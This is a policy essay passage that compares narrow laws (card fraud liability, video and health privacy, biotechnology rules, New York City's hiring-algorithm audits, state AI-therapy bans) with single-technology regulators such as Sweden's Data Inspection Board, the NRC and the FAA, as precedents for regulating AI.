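The claim that limiting liability made cards popular is plausible but unproven, and the essay gives no evidence for it. Cards were already spreading before 1971. Time described banks and retailers competing to "stuff U.S. wallets with millions of credit cards", and thieves had taken an estimated $30 million in goods and services from 15 oil companies in a year. In Federal Reserve surveys, the share of families with a bank credit card rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 38 per cent in 1977. Greater trust may have contributed, but banks were also building national card networks and faster ways to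 approve purchases. The limit applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unprotected group for comparison.

Debit cards give some reason for doubt. They became extremely common even though Congress gave their users weaker protection in 1978, under which a customer who is slow to report a theft can lose $500 or more. But the card networks later promised customers that they would lose nothing to fraud, which suggests the companies thought trust was good for business.

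There is better evidence that companies fight fraud more effectively when they have to pay for it. In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how several countries handled cash machine disputes. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson wrote that banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

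The software company HNC launched Falcon, the best-known neural network system for detecting card fraud, in 1992, about two decades after the limit took effect. The law gave card companies a lasting reason to buy such a product. That is a more modest achievement than the essay suggests, but still a good one. Congress didn't have to choose a method of detecting fraud or know that neural networks would be useful.

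The $50 limit covers only unauthorised use. It doesn't help a customer whom a fraudster tricks into making a payment herself, because she has authorised it. Congress also had to write the separate law for debit cards, because the 1970 provisions covered only credit.

### Privacy laws for video rentals and health records

In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films that Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee, had rented from a video shop. The list was innocuous, but members of Congress were alarmed that anyone could get it, and they passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. Under the act, customers can sue a video company that knowingly reveals, without their consent, what they watched, and a court can award each of them at least $2,500.

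The act still applied after most video shops had closed because Congress wrote it to cover cassettes "or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court in California held that this wording could include the streaming service Hulu. Viewers have since sued many websites for sharing their viewing records with Facebook, though courts have disagreed about who counts as a customer under the act.

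But the act doesn't cover books. The original bill also protected library records, but the Senate committee dropped that protection because it could not settle what access the police should have. Federal law also protects a person's film rentals more strongly than most of her web browsing, which is usually far more revealing.

Health records have a broader law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Congress passed it mainly to help people keep their insurance when they changed jobs and to standardise electronic claims. Congress gave itself three years to write a privacy law but missed the deadline, so the job fell to the health department, whose rules took full effect for most organisations in 2003. The rules bind insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and their contractors that handle records. If a patient asks her doctor to send her records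 to an app she has chosen, the app's maker usually has no duties under HIPAA, even though the records are the same.

HIPAA requires pharmacies to keep customers' prescriptions confidential, but it did not cover most of the business of GoodRx, a company that offers coupons for prescription drugs. When a customer used a coupon, the firms that manage drug benefits confirmed the purchase to GoodRx. In February 2023 the FTC alleged that GoodRx had compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and blood pressure, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health-related advertisements. GoodRx had promised users that it would never share such information with advertisers.

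GoodRx paid $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC relied partly on a 2009 rule that requires certain health record companies outside HIPAA to tell customers about breaches, and it treated GoodRx's disclosures as breaches. The rule covered a gap in HIPAA, but the FTC took 14 years to bring its first case under it, and by then Facebook already had the data.

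A broader law could have prevented the gap. Sweden put nearly all computerised personal records under one law in 1973, and in 2023 Washington State passed a health information law that applies to most businesses there, whether or not they provide health care. But a law for one industry can be more exact. HIPAA's rules let a hospital send a patient's records to another doctor who is treating her without first asking her to sign a form, which is sensible in an emergency. HIPAA's weakness is that Congress tied its detailed protections to the organisation holding the records, and companies now share health information much more easily than they did in 1996.

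### Biotechnology under three agencies

Biotechnology is probably the closest precedent for leaving AI to existing regulators. Scientists learned to move genes between species in the 1970s, and some members of Congress wanted a new law. In June 1986 the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing statutes were mostly adequate. It left food and drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), plants to the Department of Agriculture, and pesticides and many industrial microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The aim was to regulate a product by what it was and did, regardless of the technique used to make it.

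The framework did not hold the industry back much. Genetically engineered varieties now make up more than 90 per cent of the American maize, soybean and cotton crops. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that food from engineered crops was riskier to eat than other food. This could mean the agencies did their job well, or that the technology was less dangerous than people feared.

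#### A mosquito between two regulators

The British company Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes whose offspring would die young, hoping to shrink populations of the species that spreads dengue. Officials in the Florida Keys became interested around 2010, after an outbreak there, but it was unclear which agency should decide whether to allow their release.

The FDA took the case because it regarded the inserted DNA as an animal drug, which the law defines to include things intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. This was a strange category for a gene meant to kill the mosquito's young. In August 2016 the agency found that a trial in Key Haven, a small community near Key West, would have no significant effect on the environment. That November, voters in the county supported a trial in a non-binding ballot, but those in Key Haven opposed it.

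In October 2017 the FDA announced that a mosquito meant to reduce the mosquito population was a pesticide, which made it the EPA's responsibility. Oxitec applied to the EPA with a newer version of its mosquito and received a trial permit in 2020. It released the first ones in the Florida Keys in 2021, more than a decade after officials there became interested.

The division of authority caused only part of this delay. Local opponents would have fought the trial under any regulator, and Oxitec changed its product. But the company spent years with the FDA before the agency transferred the case. The division of responsibility between the two agencies is still awkward, because a mosquito engineered to carry less virus would stay with the FDA.

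#### Two grasses and the attempts to revise the framework

The framework also left gaps. The Department of Agriculture relied on its power over plant pests, such as harmful insects and bacteria, so its authority over a new plant depended largely on whether the developer had used genetic material from a pest. The lawn-care company Scotts developed two grasses that could survive the same weedkiller. The first contained material from plant pests, so the department regulated it, and Scotts paid $500,000 in 2007 to settle allegations that it had broken the rules for field trials. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over the second grass, which contained no such material. It treated the two differently even though both raised the concern that they might become weeds, so it was in effect regulating the technique, despite the framework's main principle.

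The White House revised the framework in 1992, telling agencies to concentrate on products that posed unreasonable risks. It revised the framework again in January 2017, publishing a clearer account of which agency handled what. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture tried to fix the problem with its own rules by judging plants on their traits and exempting some that breeders could have produced conventionally. A federal court in California struck down the new rules in December 2024, and the department went back to the old ones.

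These revisions helped developers find the right agency, but a White House policy can't give an agency a power that no statute grants, or force agencies to agree. In January 2021 the health and agriculture departments signed an agreement to move much of the oversight of engineered farm animals out of the FDA, and the FDA's commissioner publicly refused to support it. If Congress leaves AI to existing regulators, most products will probably have an obvious regulator, as most engineered crops did, but those that don't could run into the same problems as the mosquito.

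### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that screens applicants for jobs and promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

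The auditor calculates the same adverse impact ratio that lenders use, comparing each sex and race with the most successful group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes it. The law's drafters hoped that publicity and the risk of a lawsuit under other laws would push employers towards fairer tools.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job-seeker could find this information. In autumn 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

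The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers have much freedom to decide whether it applies. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same program to score CVs, one that interviews the people with the highest scores needs an audit, but one that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such software, uses it in an exempt way, or is ignoring the law.

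Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them for other jobs.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below the 0.8 benchmark. That is suspiciously few, because auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market would fail it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding a bad result can be rational, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while the result could help a rejected applicant win a much larger sum in court.

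#### What the audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. They also found that missing information about applicants could change many of the results. In an invented example, a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. The tool also selects 60 of 300 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 300 were women, the ratio would be about 0.74.

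Combining different jobs can hide even more disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between the ratio for one position and the ratio for many positions combined. The guidance's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. Each ratio is 0.67, well below the benchmark. But across both jobs the tool selects 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1.

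#### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June that year and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the main findings. The city relied mostly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, and the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

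Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that offers help with such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

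As in lending, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants rarely know what software an employer used, let alone how much weight the employer gave the result. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to look for violations on its own initiative, while the comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner from the FTC, a larger budget and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. More investigators would help with employers that publish bad audits or none, but they could do little about employers that have arranged their hiring so that the law doesn't apply.

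### State limits on AI therapy

In 2025, Nevada and Illinois passed laws that build on the old rule that only licensed people may practise as therapists. Nevada prohibits anyone from offering an AI system designed to provide what would count as professional mental health care, or from claiming that a system can provide it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The civil penalty is up to $15,000 per violation (NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*). A state agency can investigate and sue, and must tell the public how to find licensed care and free or cheap services (Nevada Legislature's *AB406*, 2025).

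Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, therapists can use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and, with some conditions, keep notes. They can't let it communicate with clients as a therapist would, detect emotions, or make treatment plans without their review. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Legislators passed the act unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025), the state department that enforces it.

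The main rule covers unlicensed therapy by any means, so it does not depend on a definition of AI. But legislators had to define therapy, and they described it as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. One policy analyst told CNN that this could include meditation or journaling apps (KTVZ). The definition could also prove too narrow. The act exempts public self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, and the Daily Herald reported that it is unclear whether a company could escape the law by adding a disclaimer to its website.

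General chatbots are the largest gap. Many state laws do not cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers do not market for therapy, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). A person in Chicago can therefore lose access to a mental health app but still have much the same conversation with a general chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards for people in distress.

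There seems to be no public record of a fine under either law. Illinois relies on complaints, and users who like their chatbots have no reason to complain. The laws have still had some effect. The Star reported that after the first laws passed, some apps blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing and waited for more clarity. Pennsylvania may have used older law against a similar problem. Ruttenberg writes in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026) that the state sued over chatbots on Character.AI that posed as psychiatrists.

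The bans could also stop something useful. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a trial of Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, with 210 adults. Symptoms among those with depression fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than in people on a waiting list. The trial was short, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, so it is a poor guide to what an unsupervised app would do. But Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, points out that neither Nevada nor Illinois gives a chatbot any way to obtain a licence. Even a company that proved its product safe and effective could not offer it as therapy in those states.

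Other states have tried milder rules. According to Quartz (2026), Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they tell users they are machines and protect health information, and it gives some legal protection to suppliers that file a thorough safety policy. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and respond. New York's approach better addresses the worst danger, because a person in crisis may be talking to a bot that was never described as a therapist.

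Bans have still spread quickly. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont joined the first two states in 2026 (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). They mostly relied on their power to license professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills that year (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Congress could override some of these laws. Kraus reports that a White House adviser has suggested federal law should override state bans on particular uses of AI.

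### When narrow laws did well or badly

The results depended heavily on what brought each law into play and on who was likely to notice a violation.

| Law | When it applies | Who has the main duty | Who is likely to notice a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on card liability | A thief uses the card | Card company | The customer, from the bill |
| Video privacy | A video company reveals what a customer watched | Video company | Customers, if the disclosure comes to light |
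| HIPAA | A covered organisation or its contractor holds the record | That organisation | Often nobody outside it |
| Biotechnology framework | A product fits an agency's existing powers | Developer | The agency, when it reviews the product |
| Local Law 144 | A tool has enough influence on a hiring decision | Employer | Almost nobody outside the company |
| Therapy laws in Nevada and Illinois | Someone offers therapy without a licensed professional | The company or therapist | Users, who may not object |

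The limit on cardholders' liability for fraud worked best. It applied to an event that customers could see, and it put the cost of fraud on companies that could prevent it and had to keep finding new ways to do so. Congress could leave the choice of technology to those companies because they lost money if they chose badly. Under New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, employers lose little if their hiring software is biased, and they are mainly paying for a report that might be used against them.

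Laws did badly when a company could avoid them without changing the conduct that caused the harm. An employer can avoid these laws by giving a recruiter's opinion slightly more weight, and a chatbot company can do so by removing the word "therapy" from its advertising. Better drafting would fix part of this. For example, New York could require every large employer to file a statement on whether and how it uses screening software. An employer that didn't file would then be breaking the law, and investigators would know where to start.

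Wording also affected how well the laws worked as technology changed. A law about cassettes could apply to streaming because its phrase "similar audio visual materials" described what the product was for. The rule about plant pests became less effective because it depended on one technique, and developers found others. HIPAA's list of covered organisations was reasonable when those organisations held most health records, but Congress did not anticipate the many health apps now on phones.

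Dividing one technology among several agencies worked well for ordinary products and poorly for unusual ones. The agencies could regulate engineered maize under powers they already had, but the engineered mosquito required a quick decision about which agency was in charge. AI products that do several jobs at once will probably raise this question more often than biotechnology did.

ECOA is better designed than most of these laws, but its record is not unusual. A lender can't easily claim that it made no credit decision, so ECOA is hard to avoid by rearranging paperwork. But applicants can rarely see discrimination the way a cardholder can see a stranger's purchase on her bill, so ECOA has depended heavily on examiners. New York copied the idea of testing for disparate impact without giving anyone the routine access to company files that bank examiners have.

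## What agencies built around one technology have done

Sweden created an agency to license computerised personal records in 1973, the same year the HEW committee advised against a US federal agency to do so. Sweden's Data Inspection Board was probably the closest equivalent anywhere to the computer agency Senator Ervin had predicted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration are better-known agencies built around one technology, and all three have used licensing in advance.

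### Sweden's permits for computer registers

Sweden computerized its tax and social security records early. Every resident had an identity number, and the public could see most official documents. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, describes the fears this caused. Government bodies, especially the statistics office, were selling personal data to companies, and anyone who matched several registers by identity number could assemble a detailed picture of a person. Public anger peaked over the 1970 census, although its questions were much like those of 1960 and 1965. People were also uneasy that landlords and caretakers helped to collect the forms.

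Under the Data Act of 1973, nobody could keep a computer register of personal data without a permit from the Board, unless parliament or the government had ordered the register. The law did not cover paper files, so an employer needed a permit to keep notes about staff on a computer but not to keep them in a card index.

The applicant described the planned register, and the Board decided whether it was likely to intrude unduly on people's privacy. The Board considered the kind and amount of data, where the data would come from, and what the people in the register thought of it or would probably think. If the Board approved the register, it fixed the register's purpose and could add conditions, such as who could receive the data and when the owner had to delete them. The owner had to apply again to add a new kind of information. The rules were stricter for sensitive facts. For example, a private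 company needed exceptional reasons to register criminal convictions. The Board could also enter premises, have a computer run for inspection, and withdraw a permit.

Researchers complained that the law threatened free inquiry. Claes-Göran Källner described how the Board treated them in a paper in Dalenius and Klevmarken's *Personal Integrity and the Need for Data in the Social Sciences* (1976), the record of a symposium on the dispute. The Board had ruled on quite a few research registers by then and had not refused one. It even allowed a psychiatric clinic to register 143 patients for a study that scientific advisers considered weak. The Board influenced research by setting conditions, such as a duty to tell people that they were in the register. That duty was a real benefit, but a general rule could have imposed it without a separate application for each study.

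#### How permits crowded out inspections

The Board, which had a few dozen staff, received far more applications than legislators had expected. From the start, it coped by using a simplified procedure for routine registers. The applicant filled in a form and accepted standard conditions, and officials hardly examined the case. Even so, according to the Swedish official inquiry report *Datainspektionen Kompetens* (SOU, 2002), the Board had to concentrate on permits and did less to check how people used their registers.

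Parliament cut back the system twice. In 1979 it exempted some plainly harmless registers, such as those on home computers. In 1982 it required permits only for sensitive registers and let everyone else register with the Board and pay an annual fee. Swedish law called this registration a licence, although the Board did not review the registrations.

The number of inspections fell after the change, although legislators had hoped it would leave more time for them. The number of licence-holders rose from 8,500 in 1983 to just over 38,500 in 1990. Permit applications also kept rising, partly because computers were spreading and partly because many registers mixed sensitive facts with harmless ones. Even with 40 inspectors who did nothing else, the Board would have had nearly a thousand licence-holders per inspector.

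By November 1988 the Board itself doubted the value of permits. It told the justice ministry that it already had a settled view on the situations in most applications, and that its advice to organisations protected privacy more than the permits did. It expected computers to become as common at work as telephones during the 1990s, and thought that nobody could examine every register in advance.

From 1995 the Board could write general rules for common kinds of register, and anyone who followed them needed no permit. SOU (1997), an inquiry into replacing the Data Act, lists eight sets of these rules, covering parish registers, direct marketing, insurers, law firms and the courts' lists of interpreters, among others. An agency with authority over one technology was now writing rules sector by sector, which is close to what Burt recommends.

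#### Why Sweden replaced the law

Sweden abolished the permits in October 1998. The Swedish government wrote in its bill that the Data Act was clearly out of date and that nobody it consulted had defended it. But a 1995 European directive also required Sweden to write a new law, so dissatisfaction with the permits was not the only reason for the repeal. Even before the directive, a clear majority of the organisations consulted had supported an inquiry's 1993 proposal to replace the permits with supervision.

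The new law applied to almost any handling of personal data by computer and to some paper files. It kept advance checks only for uses with special risks. The government was not very happy with this law either, because it thought most use of personal data was harmless and would have preferred a law against misuse if the directive had allowed one.

Sweden gave up general licensing but kept the single regulator. The Board, under another name, still supervises the handling of personal data in every industry. Its history is strong evidence against licensing every use of a general-purpose technology, but weak evidence against having one agency for a problem that occurs across the economy. The HEW committee had correctly predicted that licensing would be complicated and costly. Sweden had only about eight million people, so an American agency would have had many more registers to license.

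Sweden also passed a narrow law on credit information in 1973. Companies that sold reports on people's finances needed the Board's permission to operate, the Board supervised them, and the subject of a report had a right to a copy. The Board kept this licensing job after 1998. The job was probably more manageable because there were few such companies and the law identified them by their business. One agency thus enforced both a narrow credit law and a technology law. Neither law dealt with how lenders treated applicants, which was ECOA's subject.

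### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

President Ford signed the act creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 11 October 1974, seventeen days before he signed ECOA. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress had given it both jobs in 1954, when the industry barely existed. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission was too lenient. In long hearings on emergency cooling systems, some experts from its own laboratories disputed its assurances that the systems would work. The 1974 act gave safety regulation to the NRC and moved research and promotion to a separate agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy.

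#### How a reactor gets its licence

Under the older of two procedures, a company applies for a permit to build a nuclear plant, then for a licence to operate it when the plant is nearly finished. The company may therefore spend billions of dollars before it knows whether it can open the plant. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both permissions at once, using a design that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already certified and a site it has already approved.

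NRC staff check whether the design could withstand a range of accidents, from a broken pipe to an earthquake. A separate committee of experts reviews the safety case, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Under a combined licence, the company must pass an agreed list of inspections and tests before it loads fuel. After the plant opens, NRC inspectors work there full time.

Engineers can also combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. The NRC's guideline is less than once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. The United States has about 94 commercial reactors, so if all of them only just met the guideline, core damage would be expected about once every 106 years (10,000 ÷ 94). These estimates leave out failures that nobody has thought of, but they let engineers and regulators argue about the same quantity.

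#### The safety record

The worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, and studies have not found clear evidence that it harmed the public. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident severely criticized the NRC, which it thought was so absorbed in licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of those already running. Sweden's Board had much the same problem in those years, though with thousands of small applications rather than a few enormous ones.

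Regulators still had reasons to be lenient after regulation was separated from promotion. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

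#### Did the NRC stop new reactors?

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often point out that no reactor that went through NRC licensing from the initial application opened until 2023. They blame changing rules, especially after Three Mile Island, when owners had to alter partly built plants. Each delay was expensive because interest rates were high and builders had borrowed heavily.

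The timing is a problem for this explanation. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, when the first wave of orders ended. Many of those cancellations followed a sharp slowdown in the growth of electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis. Demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, and utilities had ordered more plants than they turned out to need.

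Construction appears to have caused most of the delay and cost in more recent projects. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but utilities completed only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The review for those two took about four years and construction took more than a decade, while the total cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, although both were already licensed. In France, under a different regulator, a reactor at Flamanville took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original estimate.

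But a count of licences leaves out designs that nobody submitted. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its design for certification. Few start-ups can raise that much before selling anything, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may have discouraged new designs more than it delayed familiar ones. NuScale did get its certification, but its first project later collapsed, in November 2023, because the expected price of power had risen and too few towns had signed up to buy it.

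The NRC therefore probably did not cause the collapse in orders, though it raised the cost of some plants and made innovation very expensive. Its rules cannot be completely separated from construction costs, because a builder that must document every weld and get approval for some design changes will need more engineers and more time.

#### The reforms since 2024

In July 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which roughly halved the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. The act also directed the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power and to rewrite its mission statement. The agency now describes its job partly as "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

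President Trump went much further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, and finish a broad revision of its rules by November 2026. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners. In another order, he told the Department of Energy to approve some test reactors itself, outside the NRC's licensing process. That department also promotes nuclear power, so for those reactors one agency again does both the promoting and the regulating, which Congress separated in 1974.

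NRC reviews have become faster. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of a sodium-cooled reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. The NRC approved construction in 2026. A review can be faster because it is better organised, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that it could take decades to learn whether the faster process is also less careful.

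### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the usual example of a technology regulator that works. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person, although airlines carried hundreds of millions of people a year. That run ended when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, in airspace that the FAA controlled, killing 67 people.

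The FAA approves an aircraft in stages. A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design, which it earns through analysis, laboratory tests and test flights. It also needs approval for its production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every owner of that type of aircraft to fix it or stop flying.

Much of aviation's success comes from what happens after approval. Crashes are conspicuous, flight recorders preserve the evidence, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates. The Board cannot write rules, but it can publicly blame the FAA, and often does. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew a similar lesson from UK regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It found that mature systems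 have several independent institutions that can hold one another to account.

#### What went wrong with the MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, which gave a wrong reading in both crashes.

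The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017. Boeing presented it as a new version of a 1960s design, so the aircraft did not have to meet every modern requirement. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down changes, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

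Boeing employees had done much of the checking. The law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and a few dozen FAA officials oversaw them. The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, but ending it would be difficult because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA would have to hire many people like them.

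The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

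Congress tightened the rules in 2020, giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act for it and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had not refitted four bolts. This time the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month. Certifying the design had not prevented careless assembly, but the FAA could respond because it still had power over the factory.

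The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are good evidence that licensing in advance can fail when the regulator relies on the applicant for knowledge. They are weaker evidence against having an aviation agency at all. Courts could have compensated the victims' families under general law, but they could not have grounded the fleet in a day. The FAA's long-run record is also far better than the two crashes suggest.

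### What made licensing workable

Only the Swedish Board licensed uses of a general-purpose technology. Reactors make heat and airliners carry people and goods, so the NRC and FAA resemble industry regulators as much as technology regulators. Anyone copying them for AI has to decide whether the agency would license the companies that develop models or everyone who uses the models.

| What needs approval | How many applicants | Testing before approval | How often it changes |
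|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish computer registers | Tens of thousands of organisations | Difficult, because harm depends on later use | Often |
| Nuclear reactors | A few companies at a time | Good for known kinds of failure | Rarely |
| Airliners | A few large manufacturers | Good, though the MAX shows its limits | New versions every few years |
| Frontier AI models | Perhaps a dozen developers | Poor for rare or deliberate harms | Every few months |
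| Uses of AI | Millions of firms and people | Varies greatly with the use | Constantly |

#### The number of applicants

The NRC had about 2,800 staff in 2024, or about 30 for each commercial reactor, though they also dealt with fuel, waste and radioactive materials in medicine. Sweden's Board, by contrast, had roughly a thousand licence-holders for each member of staff. A regulator that licensed every use of AI would be in the Board's position or worse, since a small firm may now use AI in its accounts, advertising and recruitment.

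Limiting permits to sensitive uses would help less than it seems to. Sweden tried this in 1982, and officials found that sensitive and harmless data were often in the same register. Regulators would face a similar difficulty with a company that uses one language model to sort customers' letters and to judge their complaints. Licensing frontier developers avoids this problem because there are few of them, but it would not cover what their customers do with the models.

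#### Whether anyone can measure safety

Airline crashes are easy to count, and engineers have learned from decades of flights which tests matter. Nuclear regulators have seen fewer disasters, but they can calculate the chance of known failures from physics and the records of individual parts. Sweden's Board had to judge whether a register might lead to undue intrusion. It had no way to measure intrusion, and the risk depended largely on what the register's owner did after receiving the permit.

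AI development is closer to the Swedish case in this respect. A developer can test whether a model answers dangerous questions or makes errors on a set of tasks, but nobody has a calculation like the one for damage to a reactor core. Users also find new uses for a model after its release. Some systems are much easier to assess because their purpose is known. A hospital can compare a tumour detector's answers with biopsies, and a lender can compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

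AI models also change faster than reactors, which may run for 60 years on much the same design. If every significant update needed fresh approval, as changes to a Swedish register did, a developer would have to apply several times a year or put off updates, including ones that made the model safer. The regulator could require approval only for larger changes, but MCAS shows the risk of letting the applicant decide which changes are large.

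In these conditions a regulator would have to rely heavily on monitoring after release. Davies and Smakman recommend this for AI because a system's performance can change with new data and from one setting to another. They also found that regulators in some of the industries they studied had monitored products rather badly, and that more money would help. Sweden's Board and the early NRC also suggest a risk that an agency with a queue of applicants will put processing applications ahead of monitoring.

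#### Expertise

The NRC took over experienced staff from the Atomic Energy Commission and could recruit from the Navy, the national laboratories and university departments of nuclear engineering. The FAA has many engineers but still relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the work.

Most of the people who best understand a new frontier AI model work for the company that made it. A regulator could hire some of them at high salaries and demand access to the model for its own tests. It would probably still have to accept much of the developer's evidence, so it would need strong penalties for withholding information, as Boeing did with the change to MCAS. The problem is smaller for regulating how AI is used, because existing regulators know their industries and mainly need to learn about the software.

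#### A mandate without promotion

Congress has twice concluded that a safety regulator should not also promote its industry. It split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, it removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety the highest priority. The law still requires the FAA to encourage civil aviation. Davies and Smakman concluded from their British cases that giving regulators extra duties to support innovation or competitiveness can weaken their work on safety without much benefit to the public.

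The objection to making safety a regulator's only job is that officials get blamed for accidents but not for the benefits people miss when a technology is held back. American coal plants have killed far more people through air pollution than American reactors have, and some of those plants ran because utilities had cancelled reactors. A regulator of AI developers could cause similar harm by delaying a model that would have helped doctors. Congress could partly address this objection by requiring the regulator to consider the harm from delay, without asking it to help the industry grow.

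An agency that doesn't have to promote a technology can also lack the time to regulate it. The Swedish Board had no duty to promote computers, but it still had too little time to inspect them.

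## The case for a single AI regulator and the replies to it

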